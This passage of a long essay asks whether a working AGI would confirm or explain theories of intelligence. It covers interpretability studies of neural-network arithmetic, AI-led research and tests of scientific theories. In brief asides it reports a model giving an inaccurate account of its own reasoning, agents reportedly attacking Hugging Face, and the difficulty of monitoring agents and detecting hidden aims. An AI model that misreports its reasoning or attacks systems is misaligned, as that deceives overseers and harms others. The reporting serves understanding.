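
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

   which is 1 if C is in the same place as A + B, and lower everywhere else. The number 37 goes to 14 × 37 = 518 steps, or four full turns and 66 steps, so it scores 1.
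4. The network does the same on its other circles and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because one circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the number 45 is one step away from 37 on that circle and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 37. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

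Nanda and colleagues got their best evidence by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made it do much worse. Removing everything except the five improved its performance, reducing the loss by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the formula did not change the accuracy.

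The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about the training. The network soon got all the pairs in its data right, but it did very badly on other pairs until about round 10,000, when it suddenly improved, which researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see that the circle method had been developing alongside the memorised answers since about round 1,400. The sudden improvement came when the shrinking of the weights removed the memorised answers. They still couldn't predict when this would happen.

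This is about as well as anyone understands a trained network, and it took a lot of work by hand, even though the same task takes one short line in an ordinary programming language. It helped that the identities were already in textbooks, much as Jonas and Kording thought that knowing about adders would have helped them with their chip.

### The clock and the pizza

Five months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that very similar networks can learn to add in another way. The paper compared two designs on addition modulo 59. The design with ordinary attention, which can in effect multiply its inputs, seemed to use Nanda's method, which the paper named the clock. The design with fixed attention, which can only add its inputs, seemed to use another method, which the paper named the pizza.

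The pizza method is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock face. It treats the two numbers being added as points on the rim and finds the point halfway between them. For 2 and 4, or 1 and 5, which both add up to 6, the halfway point is on the line from the centre to 3. 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and their halfway point is towards 9, at the other end of the same line. Every pair that makes 6 has its halfway point on the line between 3 and 9, and every other total has its own line. So the network can find the total by working out which slice of the pizza the halfway point is in.

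Pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, are a problem because they all have the centre as their halfway point, though their totals differ. The pizza network handles this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another. It was right 32.8 per cent of the time with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 per cent with three. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

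If this is right, somebody who fully understands one network may be wrong about a nearly identical network trained on the same arithmetic problems. That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about intelligence in general from a single AGI.

Later researchers have tried to show that the two methods are really one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

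This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, since they are prime and have no smaller factors to divide by, but an approximate version can. In the example above, 37 is hard to tell apart from 29 and 45 on the circle with k = 14. On other circles it is hard to tell apart from other numbers, and only 37 does well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and found this in networks of several designs. They describe the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan.

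Seven months later, some of the same researchers downloaded a clock network that Zhong's team had published and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They found the flat disc of the pizza circuit, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

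Parts of Nanda's account still hold. The circles are there, and removing the key frequencies does break the network. The disagreement is about how the network gets from two separate inputs to the cosine and sine of their sum. It may also be partly about words, because two procedures can be the same at one level of detail and different at another. But an earlier attempt at unification should make people cautious. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team proposed a single method for both addition and shuffling lists, and another team then analyzed networks trained to shuffle lists and found a different method.

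*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers an argument for why circles appear at all. Modular addition gives the same result regardless of how the numbers are ordered or grouped. According to the paper, a network that has learned both facts, and treats neighbouring numbers as neighbours, has to represent the numbers as a closed loop. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to answer sums with pictures. For this single operation, it took several groups about three years to go from describing one network to partly explaining what many networks have in common.

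### Addition in language models

Nobody trains a language model specifically to add, but most of them can. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three medium-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 and Pythia-6.9B 77.2.

They found that the models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A line and a circle together make a helix. To add two numbers, the models seem to turn one helix by the amount of the other, much as in the clock method.

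Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by copying internal state from its run on one sum into its run on another. Copying the full state raised the score of the first sum's answer by 8.34. Copying only the nine numbers that describe the helix raised it by 7.21, and copying a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation, the summary did better than the helix, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

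Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied much the same models in 2024 and concluded instead that the models have no single procedure for arithmetic, only many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, such as favouring answers in a certain range. The error rates fit this view quite well, because a clean method based on rotating circles shouldn't get a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Both accounts could be partly true if the neurons that apply the rules of thumb take their input from the helix.

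In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total as somewhere in the low nineties, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together, these give 95. The second path is also active in contexts that don't look like sums, such as when the model has to work out what year a certain volume of a journal appeared.

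When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach addition that way, but the tracing showed a different method. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from human writing but had to develop its own way of doing it. This suggests that the makers of an AGI couldn't rely on its own explanations to understand how it works.

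The tracing has weaknesses of its own. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the original model and traced the steps in that, with corrections for the differences. In one of the company's tests, such a substitute running on its own produced the same next piece of text as the original only about half the time. The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

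### How much anyone can explain in 2026

In late 2026, people can explain only a small part of what a leading language model does, and there is no agreed way to measure how much. One approach is to count concepts. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each respond to one thing. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening that feature made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

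Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them. But the billion is a guess, and researchers can label a feature without knowing what the model does with it. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, which are groups of features that work together. Researchers had found only a small number of these by hand.

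In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such a catalogue leaves out. They extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 and then made the model run on those features alone. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computing. A model like that can still write decent text, so by that measure the features captured a good deal. Gao, who is quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said the same year that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work."

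These figures are for models about two years old or older. Today's leading models are probably harder to explain, so the tools would have had to improve quickly to keep up.

Outsiders have made very different estimates of how well trained networks are understood. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a briefing to the US president that recent advances had resolved the problem of opaque models. Nanda, who by then worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

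They are nonetheless impressed by some of the work. In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The laboratory Transluce examined the parts of a small Llama model that were most active when it made this mistake, and found that some related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. This is rather like Lazebnik's repair test, with a fault nobody could see from outside. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program that somebody had written.

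Interpretability researchers disagree about how far their field can go. In April 2025, Amodei bet that within five to ten years they would have something like an MRI scan for AI, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. Nanda became less hopeful that year, saying that the field's most ambitious aim, to fully reverse engineer large models, was probably dead. His team turned to partial methods that help with particular safety problems.

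By September 2026, every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that month that checking models for hidden aims was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Axios reports that the outside investigators had so much evidence that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

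### Is there a theory of deep learning?

People might understand networks in general without being able to explain any particular one. Parts of such a theory do exist. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets bigger, provided it has enough data and training. If N is the number of weights,

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

so doubling the size cuts the loss by about 5 per cent. Engineers have used rules like this to plan very expensive training runs. But the rule came from fitting a curve to experiments, so it doesn't explain why the loss falls.

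Other results are better explained. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how the sizes of the updates should change as a network gets wider, which let them find good settings on a small network and reuse them on one more than a hundred times larger. Mikhail Belkin, who later argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, helped to resolve the old puzzle of how networks with too many weights can handle new cases. He and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a network grows, its errors on new cases first fall, then rise until it is just big enough to memorise its data, and after that can fall again. In some simple cases mathematicians can prove why this happens. Of all the possible fits to the data, the update rule tends to produce a smooth one, and a bigger network makes smoother fits possible.

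A theory of deep learning is probably forming, in pieces that don't yet fit together. It explains how networks learn, and would apply to a network that predicts the weather as much as to an AGI. Someone who had the whole theory might know how large to make an AGI and how long to train it, but could still be unable to explain what made it intelligent.

### When the models do the research

It is becoming less clear that engineers make even the four choices themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

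The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate different kinds of work on this scale and found none at AL5.

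Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work. Raj makes clear in *AI is now building AI* that this figure covers everything at AL3 or above, including the 26 per cent, though Ghaffary's wording could suggest that the two are separate.

The figure deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and there is no outside standard to compare them with. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both problems. The share also depends on how one divides research into tasks and weights them. A quarter of the tasks may contain much more or much less than a quarter of the ideas. The increase is more believable than the exact number, since rating errors alone are unlikely to explain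 a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

This needn't mean that people at Anthropic understand a quarter less than they did. The head of a large laboratory can know why the work succeeded without running most of the experiments. Programmers have long relied on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions they never read. Agents also usually leave code, results and notes in English, whereas Thompson's evolved circuit came with no notes. A person with enough time could read the code and repeat the experiments.

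Checking an agent's work takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, by June 2026 Claude was producing code faster than people at Anthropic could review it. An agent also differs from a compiler, which does the same thing every time and was written by people who know how it works. If an agent tries 500 changes to a training program and keeps the three that help, its supervisor may learn that they help and never find out why. The supervisor would then know the program much as Böttger knew his recipe, but less directly, because the supervisor didn't mix the batches.

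The makers of a future AGI might be unable to explain either its weights or why its training program has the form it does. Anthropic says that AI-led research could make AI systems harder for people to understand. Such research could also help people understand them, since the company already uses AI to label the features it finds, and an agent that can run experiments on a training program can also run them on a network's internals. But people would then have to check the agents' explanations, and they are already short of time for checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, and about 50 of those reached a person.

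## Whether a working AGI would confirm the theory behind it

People who do all their own research can still be wrong about why the result works. Suppose a team builds a machine from its theory of general intelligence, and the machine turns out to be an AGI (leaving aside how anyone would establish that). How much the machine supports the theory depends on how likely it was to work if the theory was false, though the team will probably announce that it proves the theory.

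The numbers in the following example are invented. Before the build, a sensible outsider gives the theory a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the machine has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it is false, the chance is only 2 per cent, because few people would build an AGI by accident. Success is therefore 40 times likelier if the theory is true. Now imagine 1,000 teams in this position, each with its own theory:

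- 100 teams have a true theory, and 80 of their machines work.
- 900 teams have a false theory, and 18 of their machines work.

Of the 98 working machines, 80 come from teams with a true theory. So when the outsider hears that a machine works, the probability they give to the theory behind it being true should rise from 10 per cent to about 82 per cent.

Suppose instead that anyone with enough chips and data could usually build an AGI, so that a team with a false theory has a 64 per cent chance of success. Success is then only 1.25 times as likely with a true theory as with a false one. The 900 teams with false theories build 576 working machines, and the teams with true theories build 80, about 12 per cent of the total. The outsider therefore learns almost nothing from a team's success about whether its theory is true.

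Both answers come from Bayes's theorem, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(machine works if theory is true) / P(machine works if theory is false)

Ten per cent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 40 to 9 in the first case and 1.25 to 9 in the second. The bottom of the fraction is the hardest part to estimate because "theory is false" covers every other reason the machine might work, including reasons nobody has thought of.

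### What sets the ratio

A working AGI is much better evidence for a theory if the team committed to one design beforehand than if it kept changing the design until something worked. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working by luck, fifty independent attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Even if a true theory made success certain, success would then be less than 1.6 times as likely with a true theory as with a false one, which would raise a theory's chance of being true from 10 per cent to only about 15 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if the team also rewrote the theory after each failure, since the final version would have fitted whatever happened to work.

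A working AGI is better evidence for the theory behind it if it was cheap to build. A team with a small budget can't try many designs, so luck is a poor explanation if its first modest machine works. A high price doesn't count against the theory, because a correct theory needn't make AGI cheap, but it leaves open the possibility that the machine works mainly because of its computing power.

The machine's success also has to come from the part of the theory that its rivals don't share. A doctor who treats a cold with rest, hot drinks and a magic stone can't credit the stone when the patient recovers. Similarly, a team might build an AGI on the theory that intelligence needs a large memory, a lot of data and a special process for criticising ideas. If every rival theory also includes memory and data, the AGI favours the team's theory only if it needed the special process, and it might have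 worked without it.

The obvious next step is to remove the critical process and see what the machine can still do. Suppose the theory implies that without this process the machine could still converse and do sums but would stop creating new explanations. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing exactly that loss is 90 per cent if the theory is true and 10 per cent if it is false. If the team starts from 12 per cent and sees the loss, the odds that the theory is true rise from 1.25:9 to 11.25:9, or about 56 per cent. If the machine still creates explanations, the theory's chances fall below 2 per cent. A week-long removal test can therefore provide stronger evidence than the original success, which may have taken years.

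### Deutsch's objection to the percentages

Deutsch wouldn't accept any of these figures as a measure of how well the theory has done. In his 2019 essay, he follows Popper in holding that there is no criterion of truth, "nor of probable truth", especially for explanations. On this view, evidence can test a theory but never makes it probable.

Popper had a further reason for not wanting probable theories, which is that the easiest way to be probable is to say very little. "The machine will work if its parts are right" is almost certainly true and no use to anybody. He wanted theories that stick their necks out. He called a theory corroborated when it has survived a test that it could well have failed, and in an addendum to *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he suggested a way of measuring how severe such a test is. If p is the probability of the result given the theory and everything else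 we know, and q is its probability given everything else alone, then

severity = (p − q) / (p + q)

With p at 80 per cent, the severity is about 0.95 if q is 2 per cent and 0.11 if q is 64 per cent. So Popper and the Bayesian outsider agree about which build is the better test, but disagree about what passing it shows. The outsider concludes that the theory is now 82 per cent likely to be true. Popper would say that it has a good record so far and that people should keep trying to refute it.

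Building an AGI can test the theory behind it only if the theory rules something out. The claim "Some program of this kind is intelligent" rules out very little, because after any number of failures the team can say that it hasn't found the right program yet. The claim "Every system with these features is generally intelligent, and no system without them is" is much easier to refute. A machine that had the features but wasn't intelligent would count against the first half, and an AGI from another laboratory that lacked them would refute the second half, even if the first team's machine worked well.

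Which tests are worth doing also depends on the rival theories. If two theories both predict that a machine will work, its success gives us no reason to prefer either one, so the team should look for a test where the theories' predictions differ. In a 2016 paper on the logic of experimental tests, Deutsch argued that a failed test gives a theory a problem but refutes it only if a good rival explanation doesn't share the problem.

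His moral views make the tests harder to carry out. He writes that any testing while people are creating an AGI "risks being counterproductive, even immoral", just as it does in educating children. He regards an AGI as a person, so removing part of its mind to see what happens would be like operating on someone without their consent. The team could instead build a second machine without that part. This would injure nobody if the theory is right, but if it is wrong, the second machine may also be a person.

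### When the machine doesn't work

A failed attempt to build a machine doesn't necessarily refute the theory behind it. The British government spent about £17,000 on Charles Babbage's first difference engine, a mechanical calculator, and gave up in 1842 without a finished machine. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of a later design from his drawings, and it worked. Babbage was right about how to calculate with wheels, but his project also depended on money, precise metalwork and getting on with his chief engineer.

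Building an AGI also depends on the team's chips, its data and the absence of serious bugs, so the project can fail even if the theory is true. In the invented example where a true theory gives an 80 per cent chance of success and a false one 2 per cent, failure lowers the probability that the theory is true from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the build were so difficult that those chances of success fell to 5 per cent and 0.125 per cent, success would still be 40 times as likely with a true theory, and would still raise the theory's probability from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. Failure would lower it only to about 9.6 per cent.

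A very ambitious build can therefore provide excellent evidence if it works and almost none if it fails. People usually take the opposite lesson from Popper, that failures teach us more than successes. He would point out that the team can't blame the equipment indefinitely. If the team says a bug caused the failure, somebody should be able to find the bug, fix it and get a different result.

### Why wings lift

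*The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (Bloor, 2011) recounts a long argument between British and German experts about how a wing holds up an aeroplane. The aeroplane was a practical success by the First World War, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, but the experts didn't settle their differences until about 1926.

The British theory came from the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who in 1876 considered a flat plate tilted to the wind. He assumed that the air breaks away at both edges and leaves a wake of still air behind the plate, at the surrounding pressure. In his theory, all the lift comes from air pressing on the underside.

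The Germans, following Wilhelm Kutta and Ludwig Prandtl, assumed that the air follows both surfaces and leaves the back edge smoothly. It moves faster over the top than underneath, so the pressure is lower on top. Mathematically, this flow is a steady wind plus a current circulating around the wing, and faster circulation produces more lift.

We can compare the theories by the force coefficient, which is the force on the plate divided by its area and by ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the air and V its speed. For a plate at an angle α to the wind, wide enough for the ends not to matter, Wick (1954), in *Study of the Subsonic Forces and Moments on an Inclined Plate*, gives Rayleigh's coefficient as

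C = 2π sin α / (4 + π sin α)

The simplest version of circulation theory gives

C = 2πα

with α in radians, a formula that Wu, Liu and Liu, in *The universal steady lift and drag theory and the physical origin*, still plot against modern measurements. Liu (2021), in *Evolutionary understanding of airfoil lift*, also includes an older rival, Newton's sine-squared law, which treats air as separate particles hitting the plate and gives 2 sin²α. At 5 degrees, α is 0.0873 radians and sin α is 0.0872. The last column shows how much weight each square metre would support at 50 metres per second near sea level.

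| Theory | Force coefficient at 5° | Weight supported per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's sine-squared law | 0.015 | 2 kg |
| Rayleigh | 0.13 | 20 kg |
| Circulation | 0.55 | 86 kg |

Rayleigh's theory was a great improvement on Newton's, but it still gave less than a quarter of the force that circulation theory did.

Successful flight couldn't settle this, because aeroplane makers hadn't relied on either theory. According to the magazine Flying, manufacturers and engineers built tens of thousands of aircraft without worrying about why wings worked. They used wind tunnels, test flights and earlier aeroplanes as guides. Even a wing with as little lift as Rayleigh predicted could get an aeroplane off the ground if the pilot tilted it more steeply or the engine pulled it faster. Since flight was likely under either theory, a better test was to measure how much lift a wing produced at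 a given angle.

Kutta had already done well on the second kind of question. According to Starr's review of Bloor's book, *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, Kutta's assumption of a circulating flow in 1902 let him predict the lift of a wing well. The British still resisted the theory for more than a decade after they had found the failings of their own. According to Flying, part of the delay was due to the war, which kept German work out of reach. But the Max Planck Institute's summary says that the British knew about the work and found it unattractive, which seems likelier since the theory dated from 1902.

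They had a serious objection to the German calculations, which assumed an ideal fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Nothing in such a fluid can start a circulation. The equations for real, viscous air were too hard to solve. As late as 1925, the British theorist Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts. Prandtl answered that viscosity matters mainly in a thin layer next to the wing, so most of the air behaves almost as if it had none. This made the German method reasonable but didn't fully derive it from the laws of viscous flow.

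Several measurements supported circulation theory. Air spills around the tips of a real wing, and Prandtl worked out how much more drag this causes in a short, broad wing than in a long, narrow one. His laboratory in Göttingen tested rectangular wings of seven different proportions, and when he used his formula to convert the results to a single proportion, they fell close to one curve. In Britain, L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams measured the air's motion around a model wing to compare the circulation directly with the lift, and the two agreed closely. The physicist G. I. Taylor added a note on why the two should be connected even in viscous air. In *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman, on an appendix to a paper*, Chapman (1925) recommended publishing the note in full.

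The comparison is especially clear for a flat plate. Arthur Fage and F. C. Johansen published measurements in 1927, just after the British had accepted circulation theory, and Wick later compared these measurements with both theories. Circulation theory predicted lift adequately at angles below about 8 degrees, while Rayleigh's theory was inadequate at every angle.

Wick also discusses what amounts to a natural removal test. On a thin wing section with a sharp front edge, the air broke away at the front even at a very small angle but rejoined the surface further back. As the angle increased, the point where it rejoined moved towards the back edge. At about 7.5 degrees the air no longer rejoined the surface, and the lift began to fall rapidly below what circulation theory predicts. The theory should fail there, because it depends on how the air leaves the back edge.

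Above that angle the air separates completely from the upper surface, as Rayleigh had assumed, yet his theory still gave the wrong force. Measuring the two sides of the plate separately showed why. At 40 degrees, the average pressure coefficient on the underside was 0.53, not too far from the 0.67 that Rayleigh's theory gives. On the upper side, where the theory gives zero, it was −0.90, a strong suction. Rayleigh had assumed still air in the wake, but the real wake contains vortices that lower the pressure. Nobody could have learned from the total force alone that most of the error was on the upper side.

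Wick found that neither theory adequately explained the drag on the plate or the point at which the force acts. The measurements supported what circulation theory implies about lift at small angles, but not the idea that air has no friction.

### Carnot and the heat that wasn't a fluid

A theory can also make correct predictions while being wrong about what it describes. Steam engines, one of LeCun's examples of machines that came before their theory, had been working for over a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no engine can exceed a certain efficiency. He wrongly treated heat as caloric, a fluid that nobody could create or destroy. He thought an engine gets work from caloric falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as a mill gets work from falling water, and that all of the caloric reaches the condenser.

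Carnot considered an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Suppose it produces 20 units of work when 100 units of caloric fall from the boiler, and uses 20 units of work to lift them back when it runs in reverse. An engine that got 25 units of work from the same fall could drive the ideal engine backwards, returning all the caloric to the boiler with 5 units of work left over. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so there can't be a better engine. The limit depends only on the two temperatures the caloric falls between, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else.

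His conclusion is right, but heat isn't a conserved fluid. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work can produce heat, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius corrected the argument. In his version, the better engine takes 100 units of heat from the boiler, turns 25 into work and passes 75 to the condenser. That work drives the ideal engine backwards, so that it takes 100 units from the condenser and delivers 125 to the boiler. Overall, 25 units of heat have moved from cold to hot without any work from outside. Clausius took it as a law of nature that this can't happen.

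If T is temperature measured from absolute zero, later physicists could write the limit as

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

An engine with steam at 100 degrees Celsius and a condenser at 20 can convert at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent, of its heat input to work. Carnot proved that such a limit existed but didn't have this formula.

Running a steam engine successfully would not have exposed the mistake, because the engine works the same whether the missing heat has turned into work or reached the condenser. In the 1850s Gustave-Adolphe Hirn measured the heat entering and leaving large engines and found that less came out than went in. His measurements tested the idea that heat is a conserved fluid separately from the limit on engine efficiency.

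Even testing a prediction made in advance wouldn't necessarily have exposed the error in Carnot's theory, which treated heat as a conserved fluid called caloric. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson used Carnot's reasoning to predict that pressure lowers the melting point of ice, by about 0.0075 degrees Celsius for each extra atmosphere. The next year his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the effect and found it close to the prediction. William hadn't yet given up the idea that heat is conserved, and he could easily have counted such a surprising, precise and correct prediction as evidence for caloric. But the prediction depends on Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, which holds without caloric.

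A successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that were needed to make it. An AGI's makers could combine a good account of learning with a mistaken account of creativity, build a machine from both, and have it work because of the account of learning.

### Which ingredient deserves the credit?

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that competence never reveals how a system achieved it. People reason that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test, so a system that passes it is generally intelligent. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. One of his examples is WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. The test is supposed to require common sense, but a statistical association between words might be enough to answer some questions. Ten models had scored above 85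 per cent, and their scores alone don't show how they did it.

People can make the same mistake about a theory as about general intelligence. They can argue that the theory implies the machine will work, the machine works, and so the theory is true. Roitblat is right that this isn't a valid deduction, but he goes too far when he calls benchmarks "of no value" for inferring causes from effects. A result that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others is evidence for that explanation, though not proof.

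Roitblat describes a puzzle that shows how a better test can distinguish two methods. The task is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed. Those corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. A program could also discover this by trying every arrangement, and on an ordinary chessboard both methods give the same answer. But a complete 8-by-8 board has about 13 million coverings, and a complete 12-by-12 board has about 53 quadrillion. A program that answers as quickly for the larger board as for the smaller one probably isn't trying every arrangement.

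When a trained network succeeds, much of what people put into it could explain the success. Roitblat lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the types of layers, the training task, the human feedback and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of its weights, though one could reasonably object that this item covers billions of numbers. The list still shows how many explanations are available for such a system's success.

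Roitblat describes a case from 2018 in which Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a network on Bongard problems. Each problem has two sets of six drawings, and the solver must name the feature that the first set shares and the second lacks. Kharagorgiev turned this into a choice between two pictures, and first trained the network on a million images made from 24 kinds of basic shape. Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for the result. If that is fair, the network's success is weak evidence for any theory that attributes its intelligence to its own learning, because a person had already done the hardest part.

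It is difficult to identify what made a system succeed, even for someone alert to the problem. Roitblat discusses a 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which a language model working alone made better diagnoses than doctors who could consult one. He notes that the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes, and concludes that the prompt made the difference. It may have, but the doctors could also have received good advice and ignored it. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the model alone with the doctors' prompts and give some doctors the better prompt.

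Something close to the ideal test happened in 2025, when Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million weights whose design imitates the way brains combine slow planning with fast detailed work. It worked about as well as its makers had said, scoring 32 per cent on hidden puzzles from the first ARC test. That was remarkable for its size and seemed to support the idea about brains. ARC Prize then replaced the two-speed part with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score came within about five percentage points of the original. Most of the benefit came from parts other than the two-speed design, especially a loop in which the model repeatedly revised its own answer.

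Makers of an AGI could do the same on a larger scale, though they would need to be careful about what they removed. Cutting the power would also stop the machine from creating explanations, but that wouldn't show that electricity explains creativity. The damaged transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip were misleading in much the same way. In a fair test, the makers would replace the part with something of equal size, retrain the machine so that the rest can adjust, and check that it loses only the ability predicted by the theory. Finding no effect can also be misleading, because another part may do the same job, as with the paired genes in the minimal cell.

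Testing Roitblat's 17 ingredients one at a time would take 17 experiments. Testing every pair would take another 136, and there are 131,072 possible combinations in all. If every run costs as much as training an AGI, the team will manage very few. It could test small models instead, but some ingredients matter more as models get bigger, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. The team would have to choose its full-sized tests well, and would do best to let supporters of a rival theory choose some of them.

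## Whether a working AGI would explain human intelligence

If the team chooses its tests well and finds out exactly how its AGI creates explanations, it will have a theory of that one machine. A theory of human minds would have to describe how people create explanations, and a theory of all intelligent systems would have to identify what they have in common, including people and this machine.

Two clocks can keep time by very different mechanisms. In a quartz watch, a crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second and a circuit counts the vibrations. In human cells, certain proteins build up until they switch off the genes that produce them, then break down, and the cycle repeats about once a day. Somebody who understands the watch completely may know nothing about the proteins. Every clock needs a process that repeats at a steady rate and some way of reading it, but a theory that general wouldn't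 help anyone repair either the watch or the cellular clock.

### Programs as theories of people

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, believed that a program could be a theory of how people think. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they argued in 1958 that we explain behaviour by giving a program of simple steps that generates it. Writing the program makes a psychologist spell out details that a phrase like "work towards a goal" leaves vague, because the program won't run without them.

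Their main example was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which compares what it has with what it wants, picks out a difference, and looks for a rule that reduces it. In a 1961 paper, Newell and Simon set its printed record beside the words of a student who had talked aloud while solving the same problem. The task was to use a fixed list of rules to turn

R and (if not P, then Q)

into

(Q or P) and R

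Much of what the student said matched the goals that GPS printed. But at one point the student decided that an earlier step had been a mistake and went back to correct it, which GPS could not do. Newell and Simon reported the mismatch as a gap in the program, so they were treating GPS as a theory that could be wrong about people.

The philosopher John Searle called this view "strong AI" and attacked it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He described strong AI as claiming both that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and that "the programs are themselves the explanations" of human cognition. Most people remember only the first claim. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs as tools for testing explanations.

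Searle imagined sitting in a room and following, by hand, a program that answers questions about stories in Chinese. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, although he knows no Chinese. He concluded that running the program isn't enough to understand a story. He also saw no reason to think that running such a program is even part of how English speakers understand a story in English.

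Philosophers still argue about the first conclusion. The second is a fair demand for evidence, but Newell and Simon had some. Even if GPS doesn't understand logic, it might correctly explain why the student tried one rule before another, just as a computer model of a storm can explain why the storm turned north even though the model contains no wind or rain. But GPS explains the student's choices only if the student went through similar steps.

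### The same answers by the same steps

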